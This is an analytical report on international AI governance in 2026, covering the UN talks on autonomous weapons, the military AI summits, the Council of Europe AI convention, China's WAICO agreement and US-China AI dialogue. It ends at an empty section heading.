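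### From a report in 2013 to agreed elements in 2026

In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg interviews Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who traces the talks to 2013, when independent expert Christof Heyns raised autonomous weapons in a report to the UN Human Rights Council. Discussions under the CCW began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has led them since 2017. In 2019 the states agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

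By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, 68 states had called for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Kahn's *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. The conference agreed only that the expert group would keep meeting, without concrete goals, according to Vårt Land's *Null framgang i arbeidet for å forby drapsroboter* (2021).

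In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, which was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Elements are passages that could go into a later treaty or political declaration, and the parties did not decide which it would be. The group met for thirty days over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as delegations commented on it.

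The delegations disagreed even about whether to describe the weapons as "lethal". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word. Most other states wanted to remove it, partly because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing.

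A deeper dispute was whether international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that it does by implication. The United States regarded human control and judgment as useful ways of complying with the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves. In the US view, a treaty requiring them would create a new duty, but it would spell out an existing one if Austria is right and using a weapon without them is already unlawful.

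The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgment and control.

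The 128 parties agreed on the text of the elements but disagreed about what to use it for. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before joining the consensus that it took the word "must" in the elements to refer only to obligations a state already had. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

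In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so, including 66 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Those 66 were just over half of the convention's membership.

Before the Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the seven countries wanted a protocol within a year.

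The conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026 and stalled the same morning. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. No other state supported Russia's demand that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Much of the week's work then took place behind closed doors. The disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing how the parties were implementing the convention.

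The United States proposed taking five years to discuss non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Most of the parties wanted a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but he describes the changes in order.

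| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
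| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Russia would have risked little legally by accepting the word "negotiate", because it could still have blocked the finished text or declined to join a protocol that others adopted. But a mandate to negotiate prohibitions would have given the talks a definite purpose, and other governments could have accused a state that stalled of obstructing it. That is probably why delegates argued over the verb until early Saturday morning.

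Russia officially argued that existing law fully covers these weapons and does not need adapting. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow also fears a ban would catch highly automated systems already in use. He thinks states should settle what they are regulating before setting a date to sign anything. That objection would have been stronger before September, when Russia joined the consensus on a description of the weapons, though only a working description.

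The American delegation objected less to the talks than to a treaty. At the September meeting it had praised the elements and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to tell each other voluntarily how they apply the law to these weapons. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but in his account the final objections came from Russia. Nobody therefore knows whether the United States, acting alone, would have blocked the word "negotiate".

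Under the new mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties can accept that recommendation only by consensus.

### The majority in New York

A month before the conference, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

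The Assembly had passed three earlier resolutions on the subject, each by a similar margin. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) report the 2024 and 2025 committee votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* and the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), cover voting in the full Assembly.

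| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 in favour | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 in favour |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Not yet voted in mid-November |

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording all contributed to the switch.

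The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to almost nothing. In Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, according to Anews. WGCU reported that at least 50 countries were demanding a strict timetable for binding rules.

Reports conflict even on where France and Germany stand. WGCU includes them among the fifty. The Russian outlet The Insider, citing The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as wanting only a political document. France said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work towards any mandate all delegations could accept, which may explain the conflicting reports.

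Secretary-General António Guterres had also set a deadline of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of that year, while the Los Angeles Times described it as a deadline for starting negotiations. The parties neither started negotiations nor concluded an instrument by the deadline.

### Two readings of the outcome

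Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. Anews quotes her as saying that the path to a legally binding instrument "is still open". The expert group's mandates support her view. In 2021 the parties gave the group no concrete goal, and in 2023 they asked it for elements of an instrument. In 2026 they asked for the instrument itself and, by a set date, a recommendation on its legal form, a question states had avoided for more than a decade.

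Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The drafting record supports the campaigners' criticism. Over two days the majority gave up the protocol, the presumption of a protocol, the prohibitions and the word "negotiate", and in return Russia and the United States promised only to keep talking.

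Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even build, so individuals and criminal groups could acquire them while states talk. Experts see no evidence that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to IBTimes UK, while activists say that armies have already deployed some in a few conflicts. The extent of their use is hard to measure because public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular strike.

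Nakamitsu is right that the mandate's wording does not rule out a treaty, but the campaigners' forecast is more plausible. A binding protocol in 2028 would need the consent of the same governments that refused one in 2026, and the mandate gives them no new reason to agree.

### Whether ministers could have changed the result

The negotiators were ambassadors and foreign ministry officials, such as Brazil's Frederico Meyer, an ambassador, and Russia's Konstantin Vorontsov, the deputy director of a ministry department. The claim that Moscow had sent no instructions is the best argument for sending higher-ranking delegates. A foreign minister can often change a position overnight, or call the person who can, whereas an official negotiating in Geneva late at night has to keep to the last instructions received.

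A lack of authority was probably not the real obstacle. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting in September that its position was unchanged and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions. In October it voted against the Assembly's resolution. Moscow had about ten weeks after the preparatory meeting to send different instructions, and apparently chose not to. Pleading a lack of authority is also a useful tactic, because it lets a negotiator refuse without defending the refusal. According to Løvold, delegates in the corridors suspected something of the kind.

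In 2021, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, and New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, called for new international law, Haber24 reported. That year's conference achieved less than the one in 2026. The two ministers' governments already favoured a treaty, and under a consensus rule the result depends on the least willing government, so the rank of other governments' representatives has little effect. Appeals by Guterres and Pope Leo XIV to the 2026 conference did not change Russia's position.

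A more senior American delegate would probably not have helped either. In a speech the weekend before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he was not talking about autonomous weapons. The American vote at the UN changed between 2024 and 2025 because policy in Washington changed. An ambassador with new instructions could have delivered a different outcome in Geneva if a president had wanted one.

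### The summits on responsible military AI

Ministers discuss the subject at a separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence and logistics. Each state chooses whether to endorse the final text, and none can stop others from endorsing it. The texts are not enforceable, and Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the typical promises as common sense, such as using AI in ways that comply with humanitarian law.

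| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Fewer than half of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña endorsed the text, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Those that did included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported. Every country might be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so.

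Horowitz and Kahn suggest that support also fell because countries unsure of their relationship with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. If so, a major power can reduce support for a voluntary text without having a veto over it. The United States did endorse another voluntary text on AI, the New Delhi declaration, later the same month, but that declaration did not deal with armed forces.

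The ministers who attended these summits did not secure the support of the two largest powers. The American and Chinese delegations were substantially smaller in Spain than in South Korea, which fits the idea that a delegation's size reflects how interested a government already is. But size was an imperfect guide to that interest, since China sent its larger delegation to Seoul and still did not endorse the text.

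The summits have led to some recorded action. The first one set up a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which published its guidance report in September 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, sponsored a General Assembly resolution in 2024 asking the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI. Only 31 member states replied. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a second resolution, which provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

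The United States had voted for the first resolution but opposed the second, saying it risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The commission clearly exists because of the summit in The Hague. The resolutions are harder to credit to the summits, because the same two governments were behind both the summits and the resolutions and might have gone to the Assembly anyway. All of this follow-through consists of reports and further meetings. There appears to be no public evidence that any army has changed how it buys or uses AI because of a REAIM text.

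### What leaving the consensus forum would cost

Governments that want a treaty could write one elsewhere. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, with all 193 UN members invited. A group of willing states could instead hold its own conference, as others did for landmines and for cluster munitions. Such conferences adopt texts by a two-thirds vote by default, so Russia's vote alone could not block one.

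The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. China has abstained on the last two Assembly resolutions and maintains what the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted by The Straits Times, calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". India insists on keeping the talks in the CCW and opposes parallel sets of rules.

Some of the treaty's supporters might not join talks outside the CCW either. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September but, in the same statement, cautioned against moving the talks out of the convention. When 96 states discussed autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, most still thought the CCW was the best forum for the talks.

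In 2021 some diplomats argued that a ban would mean little if only countries that do not produce the weapons adopted it, Vårt Land reported. Kozyulin compares such a ban to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which he considers a success on paper that changed little in practice.

These objections are strongest for the wars that cause the most concern now, since a treaty without Russia would place no new duty on Russian forces in Ukraine. They are weaker for the danger Hehir describes, because if armed groups and criminals can buy or build these weapons, a hundred governments could help by controlling their own manufacturers, exports and police forces, even without Russia and the United States.

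The new mandate makes it harder to move the talks out of the expert group for the next two years, because any government that wants to do so must first persuade its allies to give up on a process they have only just approved. Bruun and colleagues observed that the previous mandate had made states cautious in other forums while they waited to see what the group would produce, and the same could happen until 2028. The agreement to "elaborate" an instrument may therefore have suited the treaty's opponents because it made moving the talks harder, as well as because it was vague.

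## Two treaties on AI and the states outside them

Other meetings produced two treaties on civilian AI while states in Geneva were still arguing over whether to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

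Both texts are treaties, a legal form the AI summits avoided, but neither appears to have entered into force by mid-November 2026. The convention requires its parties to control how public bodies and companies use AI. The Shanghai agreement creates an organisation, and its members mainly accept duties towards it, such as funding it.

### What the Framework Convention requires

The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve a stated aim. The aims include protecting democratic processes, preventing discrimination, safeguarding personal data and making someone accountable when an AI system causes harm. The words "or maintain" mean that a government whose laws already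 achieve these aims does not have to pass new ones.

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who keeps a disability benefit. Article 16 requires the government to have measures to identify and reduce the risks to claimants' rights, including documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. For claimants who lose the benefit, Article 14 calls for enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, the government should try to ensure that claimants know when they are dealing with a machine. But the convention does not specify how accurate the system must be, how quickly the authority must answer or what happens to an office that ignores the rules.

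Other duties are weaker. Parties must promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate", and the convention calls on them to provide supervised environments for testing. They must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. The Council of Europe's website describes this as the possibility of "red lines", but the duty is only to consider a ban or suspension, and each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

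### Companies, national security and research

The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from all other companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

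*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, includes three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will apply them through its AI Act. Ukraine will take other measures, which its declaration does not identify. Under Norway's declaration, if a private bank used AI to refuse a Norwegian customer a loan, the customer should get the same kind of protection as the welfare claimant once the treaty binds Norway.

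Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that this choice makes the treaty less binding than its signatories claim, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. He is right about the practical effect. A party that did nothing about companies would be in breach, but it would be hard to show that a party had done too little. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, describes the treaty as a mixture of ambition and compromise.

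The convention excludes national defence entirely, so it does nothing to fill the gap left by the weapons talks. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Reiners pointed out that the convention would not affect how Israel, one of the signatories, uses AI to select targets in Gaza.

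Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI, this exemption may matter more than the one for national security, because developers train and test models before anyone outside can use them. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception covers a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

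One duty does extend to research. Article 25 requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", information about AI developments that could significantly affect human rights or democracy, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. This is the closest the convention comes to the incident reporting that company heads asked the Security Council for in September 2026, but the article sets no deadline and does not define an incident.

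### Who would check compliance

Once the convention is in force, the parties' own representatives will follow up on it in a Conference of the Parties, assisted by Council of Europe staff. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, help settle disputes amicably and consider amendments. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies.

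The Council of Europe's website describes the conference as determining how far parties are implementing the convention. The treaty describes a smaller role, in which the parties "consult periodically" to make implementation easier. The articles on the conference give it no power to fine a party, order it to change a law or inspect a company. Governments would review each other using reports they wrote themselves, in a format the conference has yet to decide.

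Such a body can still be useful, because a government that has to describe its AI rules every few years may notice that it has none, and campaigners can compare its report with what they see. But this pressure is political, like that of a voluntary declaration, and cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

### One ratification in two years

The convention cannot enter into force until three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. By late October 2026, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

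| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organisation | European Union | 15 May 2026 |

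The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from the fifteen members in the first row. Even if all four had come the day after that list, the convention could not have entered into force before 2027, and the first reports would not be due until 2029.

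European support is broader than the table suggests. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, but the EU declared that the convention will apply across its territory in matters within its powers. The EU countries and the fifteen signatories together include all of the Council of Europe's members except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Support is weaker among the eleven non-member states that took part in the drafting, six of which have not signed, including Australia and Mexico. China did not take part in the drafting.

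The EU took twenty months to ratify the treaty after signing it. The European Parliament backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, and the EU governments then had to approve it. The EU ratified at a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and its government planned to study what ratification would involve and then align national law, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk.

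The EU's ratification, the only one so far, has probably changed very little, because the EU will carry out its obligations towards the private sector through the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. Eunews reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, welcomed the treaty by saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The EU apparently aimed to spread rules it already had. Ratification is more likely to have a measurable effect in a country such as North Macedonia or Uruguay, if it leads that country to pass protections it would not otherwise have passed.

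### What became of the American signature

Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state under President Biden, signed the convention for the United States in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In a statement carried by Publicnow (2024), the United States praised the convention for setting a shared baseline for governments' use of AI and said it had long supported the convention's principles. Five months later, under President Trump, the United States refused to sign the voluntary statement at the Paris summit. Canada and Japan signed the convention during that summit.

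In late October 2026, the Treaty Database still listed the United States as a signatory, with no ratification or renunciation. Ratification seems very unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

It is harder to tell whether the United States still has a limited duty not to defeat the purpose of the treaty it signed, because Kratsios's general rejection of global governance may not be explicit enough to end that duty. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties either, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Whether the duty still applies makes little practical difference, since the AI convention's aims are so broad that it would be hard to identify an act that defeated them.

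### A new organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and states signed the agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026. The Council of Europe took five years to go from its first committee to a treaty open for signature. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces the idea for WAICO to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which emphasizes national sovereignty and AI as a public good.

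Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO aims to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, and manage AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, providing training, encouraging open-source development, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. No function that Magliveras lists requires a member to test a model, restrict a company or protect a user.

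The members' firmer obligations are to the organisation. They pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union's scale has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still pay what it owes. WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other governments if its Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Whether that safeguard works will depend on the members, since the Council judges each offer.

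The Council takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two thirds of the members must be present. They decide by consensus if they can, but if every effort to reach it fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. In the weapons talks, by contrast, one government can block a decision.

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members, but the correct figure is 14 if everyone present votes. A two-thirds quorum is 20 members, and two thirds of 20 is just over 13. He also warns that WAICO could start work with only three members, and that two would then form a quorum and one vote could decide. In fact both would have to vote in favour, unless one abstained and the rules did not count abstentions. His broader concern is reasonable, because an organisation that began with three members could hardly claim to speak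 for the world.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it in November 2026, making China the first of the 38 signatories at that time to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Chinese government calls the signatories founding members, but legally the organisation has no members until at least two more governments ratify.

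### Who signed in Shanghai

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names five of the other signatories, all senior. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their embassies in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

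| Country | Signatory's office | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign minister | 16 July |
| Laos, Pakistan | Deputy prime minister and foreign minister | 16 July |
| Kazakhstan | Deputy prime minister and minister for AI | 16 July |
| Indonesia | Coordinating minister for economic affairs | 16 July |
| Russia | Deputy chief of staff to the president | 16 July |
| Brunei, Togo | Ministers responsible for digital affairs | 31 July |
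| Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania | Ambassadors | 31 July |
| Dominica | Ambassador | 30 July |
| Vietnam | Chargé d'affaires, the acting head of the embassy | 31 July |

Of these officials, only the foreign ministers of China, Laos and Pakistan could sign by virtue of their office. The others would normally have needed full powers, so Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister was in the same legal position as Vietnam's chargé d'affaires. Each country must still ratify what it signed.

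Of the 37 countries that had signed WAICO's agreement by the end of July, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. No EU country had signed, and neither had the United States, India or Japan. Georgia is the only country to have signed both WAICO's agreement and the Framework Convention.

Magliveras expects that the EU will never want to join because it has its own AI law, and he thinks the organisers were seeking members in Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America anyway. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks whether they will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones. The agreement's text does not settle this, but a government that depends on Chinese models and training will probably find it hard to vote against Chinese proposals.

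### How the two treaties compare

Ratings of each treaty's obligation, precision and delegation show what it would do once in force. They are judgements based on the texts.

| | Framework Convention | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Regulates conduct | Creates an organisation |
| Obligation | High in form, softened by exemptions and choices | High on money and withdrawal, very low on the use of AI |
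| Precision | Low | High on procedure, low on aims |
| Delegation | Low: a conference of governments can recommend | Higher: a Council can decide by a two-thirds vote |
| Known ratifications | 1 of the 5 required | 1 of the 3 required, if China's approval counts |
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Outside |
| China | Outside | Signed, legislature has approved |

A treaty that creates an organisation can lead to binding rules, as the UN Charter did by creating the Security Council, so it is not necessarily weaker than a treaty that regulates conduct. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find them difficult to ignore. This is possible, but the functions he describes are coordinating rules and building consensus, and a treaty would normally need clear wording to give an organisation the power to impose duties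 on sovereign states.

China approved the WAICO agreement within four months of signing it, whereas no individual state has ratified the Framework Convention in two years. Rank does not convincingly explain the difference. China did send a higher-ranking signatory than the United States or Ukraine, which signed the convention through a vice-minister (Council of Europe, 2025), but the other countries that sent ministers to Shanghai do not appear to have ratified any faster than those that sent ambassadors. China also proposed WAICO and will host it, and the agreement requires no new law on how Chinese companies or ministries use AI. A parliament considering the Framework Convention has to work out which national rules would need to change.

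Neither treaty is likely to bind both the United States and China. The United States could in theory ratify the convention. Membership is due to open to states worldwide once the convention enters into force, but China has shown no sign of wanting to join. The United States has shown no interest in WAICO. Even if both countries joined, their research on advanced AI would be largely unaffected, because the convention exempts most of it and WAICO does not regulate it.

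### Whether treaties change what governments do

Even if both treaties entered into force, they might not change how anyone behaves. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties in general, then pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones in a meta-analysis.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the treaty design choices compared, only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Where treaties did have an effect, it seemed to come more from governments absorbing new norms than from longer-term legal processes.

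Trade agreements may do better partly because a breach hurts other countries, which can retaliate. If one country raises a tariff it promised to keep low, exporters elsewhere lose money and their government can raise a tariff in return. If a welfare office breaches a treaty by treating disabled claimants unfairly, the victims usually live in the same country, so other governments lose almost nothing and have little reason to start a dispute.

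The Framework Convention belongs to the group of treaties with the poor record, because it is a human rights treaty and its follow-up body can recommend but not punish. The best guess from the review's evidence is that it will have a small average effect on countries that ratify it. The review is little help in predicting the effects of WAICO, which barely regulates conduct.

The main objection to the review is that it pools studies of governments that chose whether to join treaties, and even careful statistics may not correct for that choice. The resulting error can make treaties look more effective than they are or hide a real effect.

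Comparing governments that ratified a treaty with those that did not can understate its effect, because the treaty may also change what the outsiders do. Suppose twenty governments each make 100 unfair automated decisions a year. Ten ratify a treaty and cut the number to 60. The treaty also makes the practice embarrassing everywhere, so the other ten cut theirs to 65. A comparison of the two groups would show a reduction of only 5, although the treaty reduced the number by 40 in one group and 35 in the other. A treaty is especially likely to affect outsiders if it works by changing norms, as the review suggests successful ones do.

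Human rights abuses are also harder to measure than trade. Trade statistics are fairly easy to compare, but abuses come to light through monitors, courts and journalists. If a treaty encourages people to report abuses, a country can appear to get worse when scrutiny improves. The review also averages over very different agreements, so a poor average may hide some large successes. These problems weaken the narrower finding, that legal form alone does not reliably change conduct, less than they weaken the claim that most treaties fail.

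### Why "binding" is an incomplete goal

A binding agreement on AI can require little of the states that join it, though campaigners and diplomats often treat binding status as what makes promises serious. WAICO's agreement would bind its members without limiting what any of them does with AI. The convention would bind its parties to aims that they could largely satisfy with existing law. The companies' Seoul commitments bound no state, but they called for a specific document by a deadline, and at least some developers published a framework because of them.

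The convention's legal form still has some value. Ratification makes a government examine its laws, and in many countries it gives courts and opposition politicians a text to cite. A ratified treaty can also survive a change of leader better than a signed declaration can. National law can supply the enforcement that a treaty lacks, as the EU intends with the AI Act. So countries' domestic law after ratification will be a better measure of the convention than the number of signatories.

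Stronger enforcement discourages governments from joining. WAICO, which places few obligations on its members, gained 38 signatories in four months, while the convention gained 21 in about two years. A treaty with inspections and penalties might have even fewer members, and would probably not include the countries whose companies most need inspecting.

A narrow duty, such as reporting incidents, could reduce that burden, because a country that hid an incident could lose access to other countries' warnings. The Framework Convention's parties could add such a duty in a further agreement, but their conference cannot meet until four more signatories ratify.

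## What the leaders of the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither government's published account includes a duty to report them. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping reached the agreement in Washington in September 2026, at the second of their three meetings between May and November. Although the delegations had the highest possible rank, the agreement is not in a treaty, and each government's public account describes it in only a few sentences.

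| Meeting | What the presidents agreed on AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, San Francisco, November 2023 | To start government talks | One round, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | That humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No known steps to carry it out |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | To launch a government dialogue | One round, in September 2026 |
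| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents | No confirmed second round, and no sign that the channel works |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | By the American account, that humans stay involved in military decisions | No published rules |

### One round of talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI in the same month as the Bletchley Park summit, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva six months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the American team was led by the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both were specialists well below cabinet rank. There appears to have been no second round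 before Biden left office in January 2025.

The presidents reached a substantive agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is fairly precise for a political statement, because it concerns one decision. But a government that already left the decision to people could comply without changing anything. Neither side appears to have changed a procedure because of the statement or given the other a way to verify its compliance.

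Experts outside government continued to meet. Their 13th dialogue on AI and international security took place in Dubai in November 2025, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS's director, Da Wei, attended, as did Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US Department of Defense. More than thirty participants worked through scenarios for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Such meetings can help prepare for official talks, but the participants cannot commit a government to anything.

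### Trump and Xi restart the talks

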